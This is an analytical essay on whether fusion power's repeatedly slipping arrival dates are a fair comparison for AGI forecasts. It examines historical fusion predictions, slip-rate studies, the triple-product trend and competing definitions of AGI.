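# Fusion power's receding arrival date as a comparison for AGI forecasts

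## What is being compared, and who compares it?

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun and other stars, releases energy by joining two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. Physicists have worked since the 1950s towards a power plant that runs on fusion, and many have expected to succeed within a few decades. No such plant exists, and the delay has led to a stock joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, also expect to succeed soon, and some sceptics now tell the same joke about AGI. Whether it fits depends on what each field is trying to achieve and what the person telling the joke means to claim.

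### What a fusion plant has to do

Windridge's *Nuclear fusion* (2018) explains that nuclei fuse only under extreme conditions because they carry a positive charge and repel one another. The Sun creates those conditions with its gravity, but a machine on Earth has to rely on heat. The usual fuel is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which must be heated to more than 150 million degrees, according to Discover's *Why Nuclear Fusion Is Always 30 Years Away*. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas of separate ions and electrons, and it has to be kept away from the chamber walls. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion* (2024), this confinement has been the field's central problem from the beginning.

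Magnetic fusion holds the plasma with strong magnetic fields, most often in a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Laser fusion crushes a small pellet of fuel with laser light, so the fuel burns before it flies apart. The leading laser machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. NIF's main purpose is weapons research.

A fusion plant would generate electricity much as other thermal power stations do, using heat to raise steam that turns a turbine and drives a generator, as Paz-Soldan sketches in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. But it must also make part of its own fuel. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is radioactive, decays within decades and hardly occurs in nature, so the plant has to breed it by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium in a "blanket" around the chamber. Arianna Gleason of SLAC,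 a US national laboratory, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, updated in May 2026, that nobody has yet bred and recycled tritium at the rates a commercial plant would need. She added that the parts around the plasma must survive intense heat and radiation for years. A laser plant would also need to fire about ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day, while NIF fires one to three times a day.

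Finally, the plant has to sell its electricity at a price buyers will pay. Shutaro Takeda, a researcher at Kyoto University and co-founder of a fusion company, told Gizmodo that solving one of these problems does not automatically solve the others. He thinks the largest obstacle is now fitting all the systems together, rather than plasma physics alone.

### Four finish lines

A forecast that fusion will "work" by some year can refer to at least four different events. The earliest is scientific breakeven, when the scientific gain, Q, reaches 1. Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) passed breakeven in December 2022. Magnetic machines have not, although Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the fusion company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo he expects some to do so within a few years.

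Q doesn't account for the electricity the machine consumes or the losses in converting heat to electricity. Suppose, using round numbers, that the heating system draws 200 units of electricity to deliver 100 units of energy to the plasma. At a Q of 1, the fuel releases another 100 units, giving the plant 200 units of heat. A turbine that converts 40% of heat to electricity then produces 80 units. On these assumptions, Q must reach 4 for the turbine to produce as much electricity as the heating system uses, without counting the magnets, refrigeration and pumps. Net electricity, the point at which the whole machine produces more electricity than it consumes, is therefore much harder to reach than scientific breakeven. Romero Talamás calls it "Engineering Q > 1" and thinks it is likely within ten years.

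The milestone after net electricity is a demonstration plant, the first to send power to a grid. Next is a commercial plant, which has to supply power reliably and at a competitive price. Years or decades can separate these milestones, so two forecasters who both say 2035 disagree widely if one means breakeven and the other means commercial power.

### What counts as AGI

AGI has no equivalent of Q. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is an economic test, and "most" leaves room to argue over when a system has passed it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In a January 2026 interview transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities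 of humans. He included physical skill and the ability to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did. At the low end, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of such agents building an Nvidia at zero.

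The same article reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers himself "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. So within a few months in 2026, well-informed people looking at much the same systems variously placed AGI in the past, a couple of years away, or five to ten years away. Part of that spread must come from differing definitions of AGI. Hanna and Bender argue that the definitions vary in ways that suit the people who offer them.

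*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's o3 model, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project could tell it had succeeded because the bomb exploded. The essay argues that no level of AI capability has comparable significance, because the effects depend on how businesses and institutions adopt the systems, which takes years. People could therefore call a system AGI only in retrospect. Even if only part of this is right, it complicates the comparison with fusion. Once a fusion forecaster has named a milestone, instruments can show whether a machine has reached it. With AGI, a forecaster who misses a date can loosen the definition to claim success, and a sceptic can dispute a correct forecast by tightening it.

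### Where the joke comes from

Nobody seems to know who first said that fusion is always thirty years away. Gizmodo looked for the origin and didn't find it, but did find two early forecasts. One researcher's recollection from the 1960s put fusion fifty years away, and a 1986 conference panel put it 25 to 30 years away. Both forecasts point to the 2010s, so contrary to the saying, the predicted date barely moved over those two decades.

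The thirty-year figure dates back to at least 1968. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints an item from February of that year with the headline "Power within 30 years". The headline reduced a looser, two-stage forecast to one number. The physicist David J. Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 to reach the grid, or 25 to 35 in total.

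The saying appears in print as a joke later. The earliest example in Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, a collection of dated quotations, comes from BusinessWeek in 1990. Robert L. Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, credits the joke to "people", so it must already have been in circulation. He added, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." U.S. News and World Report printed a version without a number in 1991, calling fusion the energy source of the future that always will be. The form is borrowed from an older joke about Brazil as the country of the future. Journalists soon also used the line to open stories about progress. The U.S. News article went on to report that the future had just come a little closer, and a Phys.org article of 2015 said the joke might "no longer be true" because of a new reactor design from MIT.

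Taken literally, the joke describes a forecast date that moves one year later for every year that passes. The number of years a date moves later per calendar year is its slip rate, and the joke's slip rate is 1. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi remembers something worse. In Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, he recalls that when the research programmes were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, that at twenty it was twenty years away, and so on up to the present. In that version the wait grows as fast as the programme ages, and the slip rate is 2. Turchi is drawing on sixty years of briefings and offers no table of forecasts, so his rule is a veteran's impression and hardly a measurement. (Takeda, who has counted published forecasts, finds that the expected wait has shortened.)

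A joke about a receding date can be fair for decades and then stop being true. Turchi notes that engineers also used to joke that electric rocket propulsion was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. People who borrow the fusion joke tend to leave this out. He thinks electric propulsion benefited from frequent, quick rounds of building and testing, which the size and cost of fusion experiments may rule out.

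### Who tells it about AGI

The comparison appears mostly in blogs and comment threads. In *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, a post of 1 June, Chambers (2026) predicts that AGI will remain five to ten years away, like nuclear fusion, and adds that the lack of an agreed definition does not help. He supports this with a quotation from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which says that AGI timelines have compressed as AI has grown more sophisticated. But a forecast date that moves earlier has a negative slip rate, while the fusion joke describes a positive one. Chambers could still be right if future forecasts stay at five to ten years, but his evidence does not show that pattern.

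World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) starts from the same joke, with twenty years in place of thirty, but argues that AGI is in a worse position than fusion. Fusion happens in every star, and people can produce it, though at a net loss of energy. Physicists also know why their machines fall short. AGI has no accepted definition, so the essay compares its builders to a folk tale hero who must go he knows not where and fetch he knows not what. This argument has some force against dated promises of AGI, because it is hard to hold anyone to a promise without a definition. It is a weaker reason to expect delay, because engineers can build a system that does most office work without agreeing on what to call it.

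Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, makes a related complaint without mentioning fusion. According to R&D World, he told a Royal Society audience in October 2025 that for 25 years he has heard AI developers promise to solve their problems next year with a little more data. When he wrote in 2026 that AGI would not come this decade, a reader commented that AGI is five to ten years away just as fusion is, "and always will be".

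### The argument on LessWrong

The most developed version of the comparison is *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its author describes two technologies without naming them and asks which one to expect first. For technology A, which is fusion, scientists fully understand the physical laws and universally agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium is building it with tens of billions of dollars. For technology B, which is AGI, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, the general view is that existing blueprints will fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars and are often considered "too expensive". The author concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and is probably much further away. The author puts a fusion reactor at least fifteen years away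 and cites the 2035 target of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, which dates the post to around 2020 or 2021. The author also gives less than even odds that fusion will achieve "positive energy" by that target.

One person replied that if fusion experts keep underestimating how long progress will take while AI experts keep overestimating it, then AI should come first, whatever the state of the blueprints. The author answered that this misrepresented the history, because people have predicted thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century and have been consistently overoptimistic. Neither of them listed any forecasts, so the exchange could not go much further.

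Another commenter disputed the premises, arguing that fusion's funding was evidence of its greater success with politicians and little evidence about the technology. The commenter also objected that the post compared the cost of a whole reactor with the cost of training a single AI model. In the commenter's view, a fair comparison would count everything AI researchers spend on chips over the years that ITER takes to build. This objection has grown stronger now that Marcus, a critic of the industry, speaks of "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI. The premise about tens of millions of dollars is out of date and can no longer support the post's conclusion.

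The same commenter denied any consensus that tokamaks would provide practically useful energy. The author replied that about 99% of people who have studied fusion would expect a tokamak with Q above 1 to be possible with current technology. Both statements can be true, because a tokamak could exceed Q of 1 without providing practically useful energy. The post also shifts between these two goals, since its conclusion is about commercial fusion but its blueprint is ITER, an experiment that will not generate electricity.

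The author's best remaining premise is that physicists know the laws of fusion and that AI has nothing comparable. The thread acknowledged that knowing the laws lets researchers rule out hopeless designs, but another reply pointed out that well-understood projects often fail to happen. Hitler's planned European railway with a three-metre gauge needed no dramatic new technology and was never built, whereas the Moon landings and smartphones did happen. Fusion is itself a poor example for the premise, because physicists knew the laws for most of the decades in which nobody managed to build the power plant.

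One commenter argued both sides of the comparison. Fusion bombs have existed for about seventy years, and the hard part is controlling the reaction. AGI might be more like the bomb than the reactor, because it would sustain itself once someone achieved it. But the commenter also noted that fusion occurs naturally throughout the universe, while nobody has observed any intelligence away from Earth.

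### Two claims to keep apart

People who compare AGI with fusion may mean that predictions of AGI are as unreliable as predictions of fusion have been, or that AGI is as far off as fusion is. Marcus's reader and Chambers come closest to the first claim, and the LessWrong post defends the second. The evidence for the first is how forecasts with dates turned out, while the second depends on what remains to be built and how fast the work is going. Neither claim implies the other. AGI could arrive next spring even if forecasts of it are worthless, and a forecaster with an excellent record could conclude that it is fifty years away.

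The claim that AGI is as far off as fusion also needs a date for fusion, and it is sceptical only if that date is distant. Romero Talamás expects net electricity from fusion within ten years, so by about 2036. In January 2026 Hassabis, using his demanding definition of AGI, put it five to ten years away, which is 2031 to 2036. Someone who trusted both forecasts could accept the claim and still expect AGI within a decade.

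## What did fusion researchers predict, and how far did the dates slip?

Anyone who claims that AGI forecasts are as unreliable as fusion forecasts needs a record of the fusion forecasts, with a speaker, a date and a defined milestone for each. The public record starts in Geneva in August 1955, at the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

### Two conferences in Geneva

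The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the conference and gave the opening address on 8 August, according to Governance Now's *Homi Bhabha*, an extract from a biography. In his remarks on fusion, reprinted in a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), he predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, or by 1975. He conceded that the technological problems were formidable. But he said he knew of no basic scientific reason why controlled fusion should be impossible, and he reminded his audience that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier.

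Bhabha's twenty-year forecast for fusion did not look reckless at the time. Dittmar (2018), in *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, recounts that fission went from Fermi's chain reaction in December 1942 to commercial electricity in 1954, so Bhabha was allowing fusion more time than fission had needed. According to TIME's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists still thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative.

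TIME also changed what he had predicted. Bhabha spoke of a method for releasing the energy, but TIME wrote that people would be turning it into useful electric power by 1975. Bhabha can hardly have meant fusion without a net energy gain, since he said that success would solve the world's energy problem for ever. That claim requires at least scientific breakeven, which came 47 years after his date. On the narrowest reading of his words he was arguably right, because an American company, KMS Fusion, produced fusion with lasers in 1974. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, notes that it came nowhere near a net energy gain.

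Two days after the speech, Sir John Cockcroft, director of Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, told reporters that Britain was already trying to harness the hydrogen bomb's reaction for peaceful uses, according to *HARNESSING H-POWER*, a press report from the conference. Early in 1958 he said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had achieved controlled fusion. Newspapers announced that Britain had made a sun of its own, but Cockcroft's claim turned out to be wrong.

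Cockcroft was much more cautious when he summed up the second Geneva conference that September. He agreed with his colleague P. C. Thonemann that breakeven might well take ten years, and that at least ten more would pass before anyone knew whether an economic power station was practicable. Only the breakeven forecast gave a date that an experiment could meet or miss, 1968. The second forecast gave no date for building a power station. According to the IAEA booklet, the American physicist Edward Teller had an even longer timescale, predicting that fusion energy would be usable before the end of the century.

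Some officials privately doubted that anyone could give a date. H. de Laboulaye, a deputy director general of the agency, wrote to his chief that month that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any existing line of research would work at all. He added that this was already clear to all specialists. If he was right, the dates that later became famous came from the more hopeful experts, because those who shared his view had no year to offer.

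### Later targets, and one refusal

David Rose's two-stage forecast of 1968 put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. Science News reprinted the forecast fifty years later and added that optimistic estimates now put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. Over those fifty years, the optimistic date had slipped 47 years from the early end of Rose's range.

Lev Artsimovich, a leading figure in the Soviet programme, is the best-known fusion researcher who declined to predict a date. Fumento attributes to him the line "Fusion will be ready when society needs it" and dates it to 1972. Fumento takes the quotation from a book published in 2013, so the occasion and exact wording are uncertain. It is consistent with what Artsimovich wrote for the 1958 Geneva conference, where he warned against underestimating the difficulties and named no year. As a forecast, the saying cannot be proved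 wrong, because anyone can explain the lack of a power plant by saying that society does not need one yet.

Governments had to be more specific, because they had programmes to plan. In 1980 President Carter signed a law that made it a national goal to operate a magnetic fusion demonstration plant at the turn of the century. In 1989 a US committee under John Holdren put large-scale commercial use at 2015 at the earliest and "probably 2030 and beyond". *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), a review that tabulates quotations from 45 texts, includes that estimate. It also quotes S. O. Dean's 2005 history of the American programme, which gives 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant; a 2012 European roadmap, which aimed at fusion electricity by 2050; and a US National Academies plan, as reported in 2021, for a pilot plant running by 2040.

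| Made in | Forecaster | Finish line | Date named | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Method of controlled release | 1975 | 20 |
| 1958 | Cockcroft and Thonemann | Breakeven | 1968 | 10 |
| 1958 | Edward Teller | Usable fusion energy | Before 2000 | Up to 42 |
| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1980 | US law | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
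| 1989 | Holdren committee | Large-scale commercial use | 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | 26 to 41 or more |
| 2012 | European roadmap | Demonstration plant | By 2050 | 38 |
| 2019 | Account of the European roadmap | Demonstration plant | 2050s | 31–40 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

The two American targets for a first power-producing plant are the best comparison, since they come from the same country and describe roughly the same milestone. Between 1980 and 2021, the target date moved from about 2000 to 2040, a slip of about 40 years in 41 years. This nearly matches the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, except that the plant was about twenty years away both times.

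The table fits Peter Turchi's version, in which the wait always equals the age of the research programme, less well. By that rule, a reactor would have been about seventy years away in 2021, when the National Academies were planning for one in 19 years. Speakers at the briefings he recalled may well have been more pessimistic or vaguer than committees that had to publish a date. But the published targets mostly stay 20 to 40 years away, whatever the decade.

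### Turning forecasts into a slip rate

A forecast date is the year in which someone makes the forecast plus the remaining time. If the remaining time shrinks by a quarter of a year annually, the date still moves three quarters of a year later. In general,

slip rate = 1 + (change in remaining time ÷ years elapsed).

An honest countdown has a remaining time that falls by one year per year, and its slip rate is 0.

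Takeda and colleagues measured how the predicted time remaining until fusion power changed. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for fusion texts containing phrases such as "years away" and "how many years", or words such as "realistic" and "feasible", and followed references from one text to others. They preferred peer-reviewed articles but also accepted reports, editorials and government documents. They recorded how many years away each text put fusion power, using the middle of any range. They sorted these numbers into those for a demonstration plant, the first to send power to a grid, and those for the first commercial plant, judging from context where a text was unclear. The 45 texts, published between 1986 and 2022, gave 23 numbers for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial ones.

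A straight line through each set slopes downwards, so the expected wait has shortened on average. The paper is inconsistent about which slope is which. One sentence gives −0.43 for the demonstration plant and −0.25 for the commercial plant, and the next reverses them. The regression table matches the second version. Its intercepts confirm this, because they put the demonstration plant 27 years away in 2000 and the commercial plant 43 years away, which is the expected order. The slip rate is therefore 0.57 for commercial plants and 0.75 for demonstration plants, so the expected date of the first fusion power on a grid receded by an average of nine months a year.

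Takeda and colleagues also fitted curves, which follow the data much more closely. The expected wait lengthens from the 1980s, peaks and then shortens. It peaks at 53.0 years in 2001 for commercial plants and at 29.2 years in 2006 for demonstration plants. They describe both curves as cubic, but the one for demonstration plants is quadratic.

The paper ends with four points from the demonstration curve, which put fusion 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now. If "now" is 2023, when the paper was published, the predicted dates for the first plant are about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. (If it is 2022, where the data end, each date is a year earlier.) The predicted date therefore slipped by about 1.9 years per calendar year in the first decade, a little under 1 in the second and zero in the third.

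Takeda and colleagues conclude that the saying about thirty years is "proven wrong, technically speaking". That is fair for the last decade, but the saying describes the whole thirty years rather well. Over that period, the wait on their curve shortened by only a year and a half, from 19.3 years to 17.8, a slip rate of 0.95.

### How much the numbers can bear

If the joke were true, the predicted time remaining would stay constant, so a straight line fitted to it would have a slope of zero. Neither fitted line has a slope that differs significantly from zero. The p-values, which give the chance of a slope at least this steep if there were no real trend, are 0.21 and 0.17, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ranges calculated from these p-values show that the demonstration data are compatible with slip rates from about 0.3 to 1.2, and the commercial data with rates from about 0 to 1.2. The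 curved fits are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. The data are therefore good evidence that expectations rose and fell, but weak evidence that the predicted arrival got steadily closer.

The early part of the demonstration curve has almost no data behind it, since only one of its 23 numbers dates from before 2000. That number comes from a 1989 report by A. J. Glass of Lawrence Livermore, and the quoted phrase, in the past tense, is that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". Without that report, there is no basis for saying that fusion was 19.3 years away in the early 1990s, or that the date then slipped by 19 years in ten years. The study also starts too late to include the forecasts by Bhabha, Cockcroft and Rose that gave the field its reputation.

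More awkwardly, the study counts the joke as a forecast. By a plain reading of the quotations, 11 of the 26 figures for commercial fusion come from people repeating, discussing or rejecting some version of it. The 1986 entry, from a panel discussion at Oak Ridge, is a complaint that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". It predates the earliest printed joke in Popik's collection by four years, and the panel is apparently the one that Gizmodo took for an early forecast. In 2011 the physicist F. F. Chen published a book meant to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, and the study records him as expecting it in fifty years. The study also counts Takeda's own earlier mention of the "longstanding quip" as a forecast of thirty years.

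Takeda and colleagues did this deliberately. They reason that writers can choose which version of the joke to quote, so their choice reflects their mood. Their reasoning has some merit, because the number in the joke did change. It was fifty in the five examples from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty in those from 2018 to 2020. But a writer's mood is not the same as a predicted date, and a search for the words "years away" will inevitably collect such remarks.

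Without the jokes, the five estimates for commercial fusion from 2003 to 2006 average 54 years, and the five from 2016 to 2022 average 22. The improvement is, if anything, larger than with the jokes included, so people quoting a joke don't explain it. These groups are tiny, though, and some entries are doubtful. For example, Dean's history appears twice, once as 70 years and once as 50, based on nearly the same sentence.

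Other entries confuse one milestone with another. A 2020 text says that a burning plasma, one that fusion itself keeps hot, will come in 2035 at the earliest, and the study records this as a demonstration plant 15 years away. Another text reports that most fusion companies expect no fusion power on any grid before the 2030s. The study records this as eight years, which treats a lower limit as an expectation. Such errors make the recent numbers look better than they should.

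The selection also leaves out people who name no date, such as Artsimovich, and people who expect no success. Dittmar, using figures from October 2009, concludes that commercial fusion power will never become a reality, which can't be plotted as a number of years. He adds that even the most optimistic believers did not expect a first commercial prototype until after 2050. He overstates this, since the review includes a 2006 text that puts commercial fusion "at least 20 years away", but his date is near the middle of the review's forecasts for commercial fusion from those years.

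### Did the date really stop moving?

The most important claim for the comparison with AGI is that the expected date barely changed from about 2012 to 2022. This doesn't depend on the curve, since the three demonstration estimates from 2010 to 2012 average 2041 and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 average 2040.

The averages can't show whether anyone kept to a date, because the study compares different writers at different times, and the projects they had in mind also changed. The 2012 figures include the European roadmap's target of 2050. By 2020 many writers were discussing newer plans, including the American pilot plant and a British one called STEP, both aimed at about 2040, and some were repeating private companies' targets. An average can stay the same while old plans keep slipping, because new plans with earlier dates enter the sample.

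The few sources that gave a date twice show mixed results. The European plan moved from electricity by 2050 to a demonstration plant starting up in the 2050s, a slip of zero to nine years over seven years. *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe*, a textbook by G. McCracken and P. Stott, said in its 2005 edition that a plant "could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years", and the 2012 edition repeated those words. The implied deadline therefore moved from 2035 to 2042, a slip of one year per year, whether the authors reconsidered the estimate or nobody revised the sentence.

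In the Gizmodo article, updated in 2026, Takeda says that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, but the figure comes from his paper, whose data stop in 2022. If the predicted date had held, fusion would have been about 14 years away in 2026.

It is less clear why expectations recovered. Takeda and colleagues point to strong results from the JET and JT-60 tokamaks in the late 1990s, and later to NIF, ITER and the first private companies. They admit that their data cannot separate causes from coincidences, and that expectations began to recover before the private sector emerged. Takeda would like to believe that the companies both helped to create the optimism and benefited from it. The paper presents this as his personal view, and it deserves some caution because he co-founded one of the companies.

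### The same forecasts as an argument against tokamaks

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, draw the opposite conclusion from largely the same material. They plot the predicted year of each forecast against the year it was made, for forecasts from 1986 to 2025. The slope of a line fitted to these points is the slip rate. A diagonal marks where the predicted year equals the current year, and the line of forecasts has to meet this diagonal when fusion arrives. A line with a slip rate of 1 runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it.

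Rafelski and Steinmetz judge from the fitted lines that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. They took their points from earlier compilations, including that of Takeda and colleagues, so the plot does not independently confirm that dates slip. Their different reading of the evidence relies on extending straight lines far beyond the data.

The regression table in Takeda and colleagues allows a rough check of how reliable such an extension is. Extended forwards, the straight line for demonstration plants reaches a remaining time of zero in about 2105 and the line for commercial plants in about 2100, which would put the first commercial plant before the first demonstration plant. The curved fit for demonstration plants reaches zero in about 2031, although the same curve puts the date expected in 2022 at about 2040. Extended backwards, it also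 reaches zero in the early 1980s, when fusion power had not arrived. The same 23 numbers give 2031 or 2105 depending on the shape of the line, so neither year is a reliable forecast for a power plant.

The plot also isn't evidence against magnetic fusion in particular, because it covers all fusion projects. The texts that Takeda and colleagues collected include a 2010 chapter from Lawrence Livermore that put a laser fusion plant 20 years away. Rafelski and Steinmetz themselves argue for small, often laser-driven devices and for reactions that release few neutrons, and they call ITER the primary obstacle to newer methods. Rafelski declares patent interests in some of the concepts in the article. Their engineering objections to large magnetic reactors may still be right, but those objections concern neutrons and tritium, and the record of forecasts adds little to them.

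They make their own forecast in the article, saying they would be surprised if a fusion reactor unrelated to ITER were not operational before 2039. They do not say whether "operational" means breakeven, net electricity or power on a grid. The date is less than thirteen years away, a shorter wait than in all but a few of the forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected.

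## Why did fusion miss its dates while its measurements improved?

Fusion forecasts slipped while fusion experiments improved. Between 1969 and 1995, the best tokamaks raised the field's standard measure of performance almost 40,000-fold. Someone extrapolating from that measure alone could have expected a self-sustaining plasma by about 2000. Forecasters now extrapolate AI performance in much the same way, so the failure of the fusion extrapolation is directly relevant to AGI forecasts.

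### What the triple product measures

The measure is the triple product, the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. The idea goes back to John Lawson's 1955 report at Harwell, Cockcroft's laboratory.

When deuterium and tritium fuse, they produce a neutron, which leaves the plasma with 80% of the energy, and a charged helium nucleus, which the magnetic field holds in. The helium heats the fuel. This heating rises with the square of the density, because two nuclei have to meet. The leak of heat is proportional to density times temperature, divided by confinement time. The plasma keeps itself hot when heating matches the leak. Ignoring losses to radiation, that happens when

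density × confinement time = 12 × temperature ÷ (reactivity × energy of the helium nucleus).

Reactivity is how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Multiplying both sides by temperature puts the triple product on the left. The right-hand side then changes little between about 100 and 200 million degrees, because reactivity in that range rises roughly with the square of the temperature. The triple product alone can therefore indicate how close a plasma is to sustaining itself, provided the plasma is already hot enough.

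Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculated the thresholds with radiation included and compiled published results from experiments since the 1950s. The fuel must reach a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre to release as much energy as it absorbs. Ignition, the point at which the plasma needs no outside heating, requires at least 2.9 × 10²¹ in the same units. Both figures assume a temperature of about 160 million degrees.

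The thresholds also apply to a uniform plasma without impurities. Real plasmas are hottest and densest at the centre, and the compilation uses values from the centre, so an experiment's listed value can exceed the threshold for a given Q without the experiment reaching that Q. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached a triple product of 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995, well above the ideal figure for breakeven, but its best Q was 0.27. JET, a European tokamak in England, set the tokamak record for Q of 0.64 in 1997 with a triple product about 40% lower than TFTR's.

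Part of the explanation is that TFTR's fuel was at about 500 million degrees, much hotter than it needed to be. Fuel can also be too cold. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) describes an American experiment, MagLIF, that exceeded 10²¹ at only 30 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu warn that no amount of density or confinement time makes up for the wrong temperature.

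### Faster than Moore's law?

We can use the two compilations to check how fast the triple product rose. The last column of this table gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Year | Machine | Triple product | Years per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (Britain) | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 |
| 1978 | Alcator A (US) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9 |
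| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | About 9 |
| 2039 | ITER (projected) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 14 |

In the 26 years from T-3 to TFTR, the triple product doubled every 1.7 years on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a review of a book on fusion, gives 1.8 years and points out that this beats Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. The claim is correct for this period, since Moore's law would have produced only an 8,000-fold improvement.

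The doubling time depends heavily on the choice of years. Starting from ZETA instead of T-3 gives 1.9 years, only slightly faster than the rate for chips. On its website, ITER describes the field's progress as a factor of 10,000 in 50 years, or one doubling every four years or slightly less. Progress also slowed over time. Most of the improvement came in the 1970s, and from 1984 to 1995 a doubling took about four years.

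Brian Potter rejects the comparison altogether in *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history of the field from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He instead compares fusion with other technologies at the stage when they barely worked. Edison's light bulbs lasted 14.5 hours in 1879 and nearly 1,400 hours a year later. Marconi increased the range of radio from about 30 feet to 2,100 miles in seven years. Fission reactors went from half a watt in 1942 to ten million watts in 1954. By those standards, doubling every two years is very slow, and a machine that barely works is still useless when it becomes twice as good.

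The fission example is not quite fair, because Fermi's reactor sustained its own reaction in 1942. Fission's twenty-million-fold rise in power therefore came after the step that corresponds to ignition, while fusion's improvement came before it. Potter's main point still holds, because chip makers could sell each generation of chips to fund the next, but a tokamak at a tenth or even a fifth of the ignition threshold has no electricity to sell.

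Potter also partly excuses the field because Edison and Marconi drew on decades of earlier research into electricity, whereas fusion researchers had to discover how hot plasmas behave while building the machines.

### A forecast from 1997

A forecaster who extended the curve in 1997 would have predicted that a tokamak would reach ignition conditions in the middle of 1998. The best result was TFTR's 7.9 × 10²⁰, set in 1995, and the ideal threshold for ignition was 3.7 times higher, or 1.9 doublings away. At 1.8 years per doubling, that would take 3.4 years from the record. Since nobody had beaten the record by 1997, the forecaster might have counted the 3.4 years from then instead, which would have given 2000.

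A more careful forecaster could have allowed for the difference between ideal and real plasmas by aiming for the value now projected for ITER, 9.4 times TFTR's. That is 3.2 doublings, which puts the date at the end of 2000, or at 2008 if the forecaster also uses the slower pace since 1984. By coincidence, 2008 was also when ITER's designers, who finished their first design in 1997, expected to complete a machine that would ignite.

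In Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, no tokamak has beaten the record triple product that TFTR set thirty years earlier. Wurzel and Hsu expect ITER to reach its projected triple product in 2039. If it does, even the careful forecast will have been about 31 years too early.

Almost all of ITER's projected improvement over TFTR comes from its confinement time, which should be about 13 times as long, at 3.7 seconds against 0.28. Its plasma should be 1.5 times as dense and less than half as hot. The reliable way to hold heat longer is to build a bigger machine. According to IFP, doubling the radius of a tokamak might make the confinement time four times longer, because heat and particles have further to travel before they escape. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* notes that this growth in size also raised the cost.

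The curve therefore depended on a series of construction projects. Princeton planned TFTR in the early 1970s, switched it on in 1982 and set its record thirteen years later. JET started up six months after TFTR. The records of the 1990s came from decisions governments made some twenty years earlier, when they were paying for larger and larger tokamaks. By 1997 the United States had cancelled three proposed successors to TFTR and shut TFTR itself down, and ITER's builders did not break ground for another nine years, so no machine that could produce the next doubling was under construction.

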